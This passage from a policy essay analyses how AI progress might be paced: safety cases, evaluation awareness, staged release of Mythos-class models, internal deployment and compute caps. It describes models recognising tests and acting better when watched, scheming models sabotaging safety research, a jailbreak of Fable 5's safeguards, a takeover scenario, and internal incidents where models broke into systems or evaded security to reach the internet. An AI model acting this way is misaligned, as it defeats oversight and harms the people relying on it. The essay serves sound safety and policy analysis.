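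Greenblatt's figures suggest that the limit is hard to meet. If the good news and the tenfold reduction are independent, there is about a 9% chance of getting both, and the remaining risk would then be 0.3%, still slightly over the limit. With the fourfold reduction, it would be 0.75%. The 3% and the 15% are one person's guesses, and someone who thinks scheming is unlikely would start much closer to the limit. Greenblatt replies that even experts two to four times more optimistic than he is wouldn't expect to rule out scheming with confidence.

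A convincing case would also need security that could withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and he thinks no company is likely to achieve that in four years. AI could speed up the safety work, perhaps adding the equivalent of six years. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases, because a scheming model could sabotage the research.

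Greenblatt also expects companies to carry on without a safety case. Waiting for one could take many years, and the company would fall behind the frontier. He thinks a company that is clearly more responsible than its rivals probably shouldn't wait, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. The leaders of less responsible companies will believe the same about themselves. He wrote this before the delays of 2026, at a time when few companies had said publicly that slowing down might ever be good. The industry has since changed on that point, but delays of a few weeks don't show whether a company would wait for years.

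Some of Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases in general. He would rather have companies study the risk openly than collect material for a conclusion they have already chosen. Feakins and colleagues answer that he is describing paper safety, and that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They are right about the ideal, but the Nimrod's safety case was supposed to follow it too, and the people who wrote it had less money at stake than a company about to launch a frontier model.

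### Models that recognise tests

Most evidence about whether a model would try to cause harm comes from putting it in a staged situation and watching what it does. That works best if the model can't tell the situation is staged, but recent models often can.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 give the most detailed figure for how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects figures from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, but these measure different things and can't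 be used to rank the two companies' models.

| Model | What testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness of a test that shaped a choice | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Awareness put into words | 33.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Awareness in the model's written reasoning | 9.6% |
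| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 2.8% |

*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports an older result from yet another measure. In about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested probably misses some cases when it recognizes a test without saying so. Iyer notes that Astra could control what appeared in its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6's unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, while its success at identifying tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

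A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a new training method cut the rate of scheming behaviour from over 10% to under 1%. The same researchers found that awareness of being tested itself reduced the bad behaviour, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use, even though it sounds like the kind of evidence Greenblatt is asking for. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that treats a scene as fictional may do something it would never do for real.

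Developers therefore need to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, and in which direction. One way to find out is to dampen the internal activity that goes with suspecting a test, then run the test again. cheema credits Anthropic with measuring how often this awareness occurs, but complains that its latest card has little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour.

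A safety case is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. In a simple example, a safe model always passes a test, and a scheming model passes only when it recognises the test. If the schemer recognised it 43% of the time (the Mythos figure, used only as an illustration), a pass would lower the estimated probability of scheming from 3% to only about 1.3%. One pass would lower it to Greenblatt's 0.25% only if the schemer recognised the test no more than about 8% of the time. Running more tests helps less than one might hope, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise others like it.

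Models are less likely to mistake real work for a test. Iyer puts test awareness at only 0.76% in OpenAI's original internal sessions, compared with Astra's 9.6%. Company records of how a model behaves when staff use it for ordinary jobs are therefore valuable evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's answer is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. In his September essay he committed Anthropic to hosting them, and they now work there. Their job is to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company.

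An embedded evaluator could check several assumptions in the biological example that an ordinary reader of a system card can't. With access to internal messages and logs, an evaluator can often tell whether the red team tested the same safeguards that customers will face, whether the company dropped an unfavourable result, and whether it really fixed the last jailbreak within a month. Evaluators could also confirm that a company has stopped a training run when it says it has.

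Access gives evaluators the company's evidence, but that evidence may not be enough to show that a model is safe to release. Even with full access, they wouldn't know how many novices would persist for 120 days or whether a well-behaved model was scheming, because nobody has that knowledge.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison shows why the power to act matters. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Supervisors have legal powers, whereas evaluators invited in by a company can mainly report what they find.

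### Should progress depend on safety cases?

Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks pacing based on safety cases is the wrong way to slow AI down at the moment. One of his two main objections is that it acts too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which is dangerous even if the driver knows where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company that gets close to building a model too dangerous to deploy has already created something worth stealing, and a thief could use it without convincing auditors that it is safe.

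Westover also thinks a promise to stop later does little for cooperation. Rivals have no particular reason to believe it, but they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. And if deploying a model or giving it risky tests can trigger a halt, companies have a reason to do less of both, which would leave the public less aware of what the models can do.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement in complicated disputes while companies pressed them to approve. He expects the auditors to give in and let companies continue much as before, now with official approval. He adds that the system could also hold models back for too long. He would rather limit AI research directly, with compute caps or a delay before companies can use new models for it,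 while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

Amodei has the opposite preference. Lifland quotes him as favouring rules that block the training or deployment of a model when it crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a rule is attractive because it slows only dangerous models and lets a company shorten its own delay by doing better safety work, whereas a cap on computing power makes careful and careless companies wait equally long.

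This version also avoids part of Westover's first objection. He describes a system that blocks only deployments and ignores theft, but Amodei's rule would also cover training and security. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government to be able to block either step. This would let the government intervene earlier, but someone would still have to judge how close a model is to being dangerous. Lifland supports these powers but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

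The second objection is harder to answer. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't think competence and moderate caution will be enough for later ones. If Westover is right that no one can make a convincing case for a dangerously capable model, then auditors who took the burden of proof seriously would reject every such model, and Amodei's rule would amount to the pause he opposes. If they accepted weak cases, the rule would cause little delay. The outcome would depend on who chose the auditors and whether the auditors could refuse a company that had already spent billions of dollars on a finished model.

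## How does staged release work, and what does it gain?

In a staged release, a developer widens access to its model step by step and decides at each step whether to continue, stop or go back. The developer may be able to show that the model is safe for fifty software companies to use, even if it can't show that it is safe for everyone. It hopes to find the model's faults while few people can exploit them, and to give defenders time to prepare.

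### The steps of a staged release

Access can widen because more people can use the model or because the same people can do more with it. *Staged release*, a forum post about what the term means, lists several forms. A developer can release a weaker version first, admit only a few users, or leave out features such as fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain the model for their own purposes. A cautious release of a dangerous model might combine them like this:

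| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer watches | What should send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own systems | Capability tests, unauthorised actions, attempts to avoid monitoring | A dangerous ability that the safeguards can't contain |
| Selected partners | Vetted organisations | What experts can do with the model, and signs that outsiders are using a partner's account | Misuse or a leak of access |
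| General release with broad blocks | Anyone | Jailbreaks, suspicious patterns across accounts, false alarms | A jailbreak that opens up a whole class of harmful tasks |
| Narrower blocks | Anyone, with extra abilities for verified users | Harmful requests that now get through | A rise in misuse |
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own machines | Public reports only | Nothing, because the developer can't go back |

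A developer learns from a stage of release only if the stage lasts long enough for problems to appear and someone is looking for them; otherwise, the stage only delays wider release.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI made the term "staged release" familiar in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. It published the weights of a 124-million-parameter version in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter version in November. OpenAI could have stopped after any of these steps.

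By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and researchers at Cornell University had found that readers rated the full version's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's. The worst fears about GPT-2 now seem exaggerated, though the early stages helped people find that out. The delay was also less effective than it looked, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full version in August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

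OpenAI took most of its precautions with GPT-4 before release. It finished training the model in August 2022 and tested it for about seven months, with help from more than 50 outside experts, before announcing it in March 2023. Microsoft had already put a version of GPT-4 into a limited preview of its Bing search engine in February. Within days the chatbot had insulted and threatened ordinary users, mostly in long conversations, so Microsoft capped conversations at a few turns. Months of expert testing hadn't prevented the problem, but Microsoft could still restrict the chatbot because it ran the service and hadn't yet opened it to everyone.

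### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally in February 2026. On 7 April it published a system card, which *The Deferral Trap* says is 244 pages long, but announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

The reason was the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all of them without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times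 without detecting it.

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before relying on them for a model like Mythos.

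Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June. They came from over 15 countries and included organisations in power, water and healthcare, sectors that were mostly missing from the original group.

### What the defenders found and fixed

After the first month or so, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

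By October the total was much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these had a high or critical rating. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, but outsiders can't easily check this estimate.

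A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The public figures on fixes cover open-source software, where progress has been much slower.

| Date | Flaws in open-source software | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 found, of which 2,736 were in the public ledger | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 found, of which 7,349 were in the public ledger | 217 |

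The May figures come from a dashboard that Coopersmith shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The later figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck calculates that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in two months while recording only 15 more fixes.

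These figures probably understate the repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes while its ledger listed only 202. The ledger also leaves out what partners fixed in their own code, where the programme has probably done the most good. A company can tell its engineers to repair its own product, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. After someone had confirmed a serious bug and written a report, patching it took two weeks on average.

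The severity ratings are also less reliable than they appear from the totals. Among the flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the rest. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could still publish how many flaws its partners have repaired.

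VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That doesn't follow, because a flaw that defenders fixed before attackers learned about it would look the same in the data as one that nobody wanted to exploit.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

A head start is worth more if the model can do things that other models can't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw and then developing an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it.

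Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI says some people had judged the two models equal partly because of tests on an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received.

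The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. A better model could explain the increase, but so could the free computing, worth up to $100 million, spent on the search. The security startup AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges better which flaws matter, which would save people time.

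If the model's clearest advantage is turning known flaws into attacks, the most dangerous period may begin when a software company publishes a patch. The patch helps attackers locate the flaw, and customers who haven't installed it are still exposed. In that case, defenders should use a head start to get customers to update sooner, because finding more flaws won't help those who haven't installed the patch.

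### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards, as are the later 5.1 versions. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and send them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities, and vetted defenders also got the dangerous ones.

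Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed, but a week later it called them "robust enough for a general release". They must have been close to ready, since Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch. But nobody outside Anthropic could tell what standard the safeguards had met in those seven days.

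Anthropic published some of its evidence. In a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting faults, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, reasoning that a jailbreak that only slightly widens what gets through may still produce nothing dangerous.

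*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an August update then cut the biology blocks by about 85% but kept those on virology and toxicology. Anthropic continued to release separate general and restricted versions with the 5.1 models in September and the 5.2 models in November, when it invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

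Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Red Team Access adds authorised attempts to break into systems. Specialized Access, which existing Glasswing members receive, has the fewest safeguards. The Hacker News reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. Without approved access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

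### How long the head start lasts

Defenders benefit from early access until attackers can use a similar model freely. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Some rivals caught up faster. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in mid-May, barely five weeks after Glasswing began, that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI's comparison of the ordinary GPT-5.5 with the final Mythos Preview suggests Anthropic's lead lasted longer. That lead had clearly gone by 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also restricted its models' cyber abilities, so matching Anthropic didn't automatically make them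 available to attackers.

The more important deadline is when open-weight models catch up, because users can remove their safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones, had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. Counting from April 2026, open-weight models would catch up in July by the first estimate and November by the second. Both estimates are for general ability, and the lag in hacking could be longer or shorter. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in exploit development, other developers may have needed longer than usual to match it.

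Defenders can't use all of that time. Suppose someone finds a flaw on the first day, and confirming and reporting it takes two weeks. The patch takes another two weeks, the average for serious bugs in Anthropic's scans. The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users can update. That makes about 73 days, ten days longer than the gap between the start of Glasswing and the release of Fable 5. Many partners had begun a few weeks before the announcement, and Fable's safeguards were meant to protect everyone else after June. Without those safeguards, nine weeks would have been too short even for many flaws that defenders found immediately.

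A longer head start helps only if defenders are still fixing flaws. At 15 recorded fixes in eight weeks, another six months would add about 50 to Anthropic's open-source ledger. Paying people to check reports and write patches would probably protect more users than keeping the model restricted for another month. Anthropic seems to agree, since it said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

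### How staged release fails

Staged release gains time for repairs, but slow repairs waste that time, and a jailbreak can end the restrictions early. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write a demonstration exploit. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their launch. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

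Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor bypass. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero, and the episode is poor evidence that attackers could access the capabilities that made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding. Government testers described both the old and the new safeguards as extremely strong.

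The dispute shows why developers need to decide in advance what would make them go back a step. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

The Amazon technique would score low on at least the first question. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. But its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and a developer should want to act well before that.

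A badly chosen partner might also misuse the model, employ someone who does, or let an attacker steal its login. Suppose each partner has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 5% with 50 partners and 18% with 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, and at that scale leaks would be practically certain. Vetting matters most at the Red Team level, where the safeguards stopped none of the test tasks.

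Anthropic can cut off a partner, and it keeps 30 days of records from these models to look for misuse, but it has no such control over a copy. If someone steals or publishes the weights, every later stage becomes pointless. A rival might also collect many of the model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Fable's classifiers are also meant to block this, because the rival could release the resulting model without safeguards.

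### When small steps need stages

*Staged release* gives reasons to doubt that developers gain much from this effort. Few new models are far better than the ones people already use, so there is usually no large jump in capability to spread out over time. A developer may also learn little more from a slow rollout if it already tests its models well, leaves a margin for error, guards against jailbreaks and monitors use.

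The post makes two exceptions. Staged release matters more when a fairly small advance could enable catastrophic misuse, and when developers are bad at assessing risks before release or preventing misuse afterwards. In those cases, the post tentatively recommends withholding fine-tuning and powerful supporting software at first, or giving fuller access only to trusted users or to a group small enough to monitor closely.

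There was a good case for staging Mythos Preview even by this sceptical standard, because the model was well ahead of trend at developing exploits and Anthropic said in May that no company had strong enough safeguards for such a model. The case for staging later versions is less obvious, since the public already had Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra when Fable 5.2 arrived. But once models are this capable, the size of the latest improvement is a poor guide to the danger. A small gain could let a model complete an attack that previously failed at the last step, so developers should decide on stages by testing whether a new model can complete such attacks, not by comparing average scores.

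### Large companies and everyone else

Selected access gives some companies a tool that their competitors can't buy. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, says Glasswing limited Mythos at launch to "a few major technology companies". Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so smaller security firms had reason to worry about losing customers. HaystackID, a legal technology company, raises the possibility in its newsletter that insurers might charge organisations outside the programme more.

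Anthropic replies that it chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small business that uses Windows or Firefox benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, without needing the model. Giving early access to 50 small businesses would have protected far fewer people.

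That defence is convincing for shared software, but weaker for a regional hospital with a custom system or a small security firm that competes with a partner. The October programme helps because organisations can apply instead of waiting for an invitation. Still, a hospital with no security team may struggle to apply or to use what it gets, and the public models block most security work. Anthropic could reduce the unfairness by publishing its selection criteria, deciding applications within a fixed time and paying independent experts to scan the systems of organisations that can't do it themselves.

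## Is public release the right step to delay?

A staged release limits what people outside a company can do with a model, but the company's own staff may have full access from the start. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced Project Glasswing. Starting with internal use makes sense if the main danger is that criminals will get the model, but much less sense if the main danger is that AI will help build a successor nobody can control.

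### How a model shapes its successors

In mid-2026, Lifland argued in *Beware delaying public deployment* that developers shouldn't delay a release unless they also slow down development and internal use. He is mainly worried about a takeover, either by AI with goals of its own or by AI that serves one person or a small group. He describes a simplified cycle:

1. A company starts using a new model internally, where it can do AI research on its own.
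2. The model helps to build a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does.
4. If not, the company puts the successor to work on the next model, and the cycle repeats.

Lifland thinks the successor's goals depend on the model that built it, so the best time to intervene is before that model starts work. Safety checks at the third step, where the catastrophe happens, may come too late. By the time a model could take over, it might fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. It might also be so useful that the company releases it anyway.

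He illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project. An AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have stopped it.

The scenario explains the argument but isn't evidence for it. The argument also depends on AI doing most of the research. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but may soon be able to. Until then, people have many chances to notice that a new model has the wrong goals.

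Better evidence supports the simpler point that models can be dangerous inside a company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that internal use could bring unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model's weights could, because someone might steal them. OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI paused training that September after another internal failure, in which a model got around security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. Neither incident involved a model passing bad goals to its successor, but delaying a public release wouldn't have prevented either of them.

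### The gap between the company and the public

If a company delays only the release, its internal models move further ahead of the ones everyone else can use. Fable 5, the public version of a Mythos-class model, came out 15 weeks after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. A delay that seems harmless now could matter more later if AI improves faster, because the same 15 weeks would then mean a larger difference in ability.

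Lifland sees several drawbacks to delaying public release. People outside the company have less time to understand a new ability before the next one arrives. The company and perhaps a few officials have powerful tools that nobody else can use. Outside researchers have to do their safety work with weaker models, and the public misses out on AI that might help people reason and cooperate better. He thinks giving access only to selected partners, as Anthropic did, loses most of the benefits of public release.

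A company can deal with part of this problem without a release by publishing test results, reporting incidents and letting outside evaluators use its best model. Governments would then learn much of what they need to know. However, reading about a model doesn't let anyone else use it, so the argument about concentrated power is harder to answer than the argument about public awareness.

Lifland tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because he didn't think it posed a significant risk of global catastrophe. For models that can automate all or nearly all of AI research, he thinks companies should release them publicly before using them for that research. He adds that a model too dangerous for any kind of use may be too dangerous to train.

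Lifland's conclusion about Mythos is hard to accept. A model can cause enormous damage without threatening the whole world, and Mythos was unusually good at turning software flaws into working attacks. An immediate release would have given attackers that ability before Anthropic had adequate safeguards and Mozilla and others had used the model to repair their software. The gap may also have done harm, but nobody has shown that a few months of it did as much. His argument is stronger for a future model that can do most of a company's research.

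### The objections Lifland concedes

Lifland accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes people safer in the short term. He is unsure about the following one to five years, because a public release also shows people what the models can do and lets more defenders prepare. He thinks delay is probably harmful in the longer run. The worst weapons may come from technologies that a future superintelligence invents, and specific defences against today's attacks might not help much against those weapons.

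He also distinguishes between biology and cybersecurity. Defending against an engineered virus is probably harder than defending against a cyberattack, but a developer can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. If those refusals work, the developer can release the model for other uses. The concession on misuse therefore applies most strongly when a model has a dangerous ability and the safeguards for it aren't ready, which is how Anthropic described Mythos.

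Lifland says the biggest downside of release is plausibly that it would speed up rivals' research. Other companies could use the model to automate their own research or train their models on its answers, so dangerous AI would arrive sooner and the leading company would lose some of its lead. He guesses that the benefits of release are still larger, but gives no numbers. The objection is awkward for someone whose main fear is AI that speeds up AI research, because a public release could speed it up at many companies at once. A developer can try to block such use, as Anthropic has begun to do, and Lifland's argument depends a good deal on whether this works.

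Lifland also thinks it "very possible" that delaying releases will lead companies to delay internal use or development as well. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April and delayed pretraining in November, but the first decision may not have caused the second, and OpenAI's internal restrictions in July followed a security breach. Lifland asks people who support delayed releases for this reason to say so openly. That seems fair, since otherwise they might count a delayed release as a success even if nothing else changes.

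Internal use can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, saw new kinds of failure and paused access. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. Lifland accepts this benefit, but would rather have companies start with less sensitive work than AI research. OpenAI's experience fits that advice, because it learned a lot from a small trial it could stop.

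### Waiting periods

A waiting period delays the step that worries Lifland most. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to make chip calculations more efficient or write data-filtering code. Banning all help from AI would therefore stop much ordinary engineering. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would still allow older models to help, and a government agency could extend it substantially.

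Anthropic's 14-day version covers each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. As Häggström quotes it, the commitment rules out only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so staff could still use the new model for safety research from the first day.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a stricter rule might operate. A developer regularly saves versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Before using one internally for anything except safety testing, it would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights, and then wait. Lawmakers might set the wait at 10 days at first and raise it to 90. The hash would let the auditor check later that the company had used the same version it tested.

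The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang fears that if the rule also stopped training, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would pile up until training restarted. The auditor would compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, to prevent developers from avoiding the rule through many small upgrades. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

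*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a longer delay, in which companies should use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months have passed since it finished training. This would also give people more time to catch a model that might sabotage research or try to pass its own goals to its successor.

### Caps on computing power

Governments could instead limit the share of its computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

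In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64% to 19%. It raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. The company can therefore slow its work on future models while giving the public more access to existing ones, whereas delaying a release restricts public access without slowing that work.

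It is hard to decide what counts as capability research, because a project that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, but they admit there are many borderline cases and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan. A broad definition makes cheating harder, but it could restrict safety work that happens to improve the model.

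Lifland and colleagues suggest another way to enforce a limit. Companies might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. Few companies would want to give their best new training methods to competitors, so auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a safety project was really about capabilities.

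A policy can also be designed to take effect only when the danger is serious enough. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed that governments identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would avoid slowing harmless research, but it would require good measurements of a process that might speed up quickly.

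### How much time these measures would gain

The AI Futures Project has a model of how quickly AI could improve as it takes over more of the research. Lifland used it to estimate how much waiting periods would delay full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. For the 15% cap, Larsen and Dean give a rougher estimate of the delay to an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement driven by AI research.

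| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
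| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on capability research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A wait can delay a milestone by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. But the total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström estimates that six 14-day waits would delay a milestone by 84 days, which effectively assumes that progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half that.

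The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because research continues while the training run is on hold. When the run starts, the company may have better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even several times the estimate would be weeks at most.

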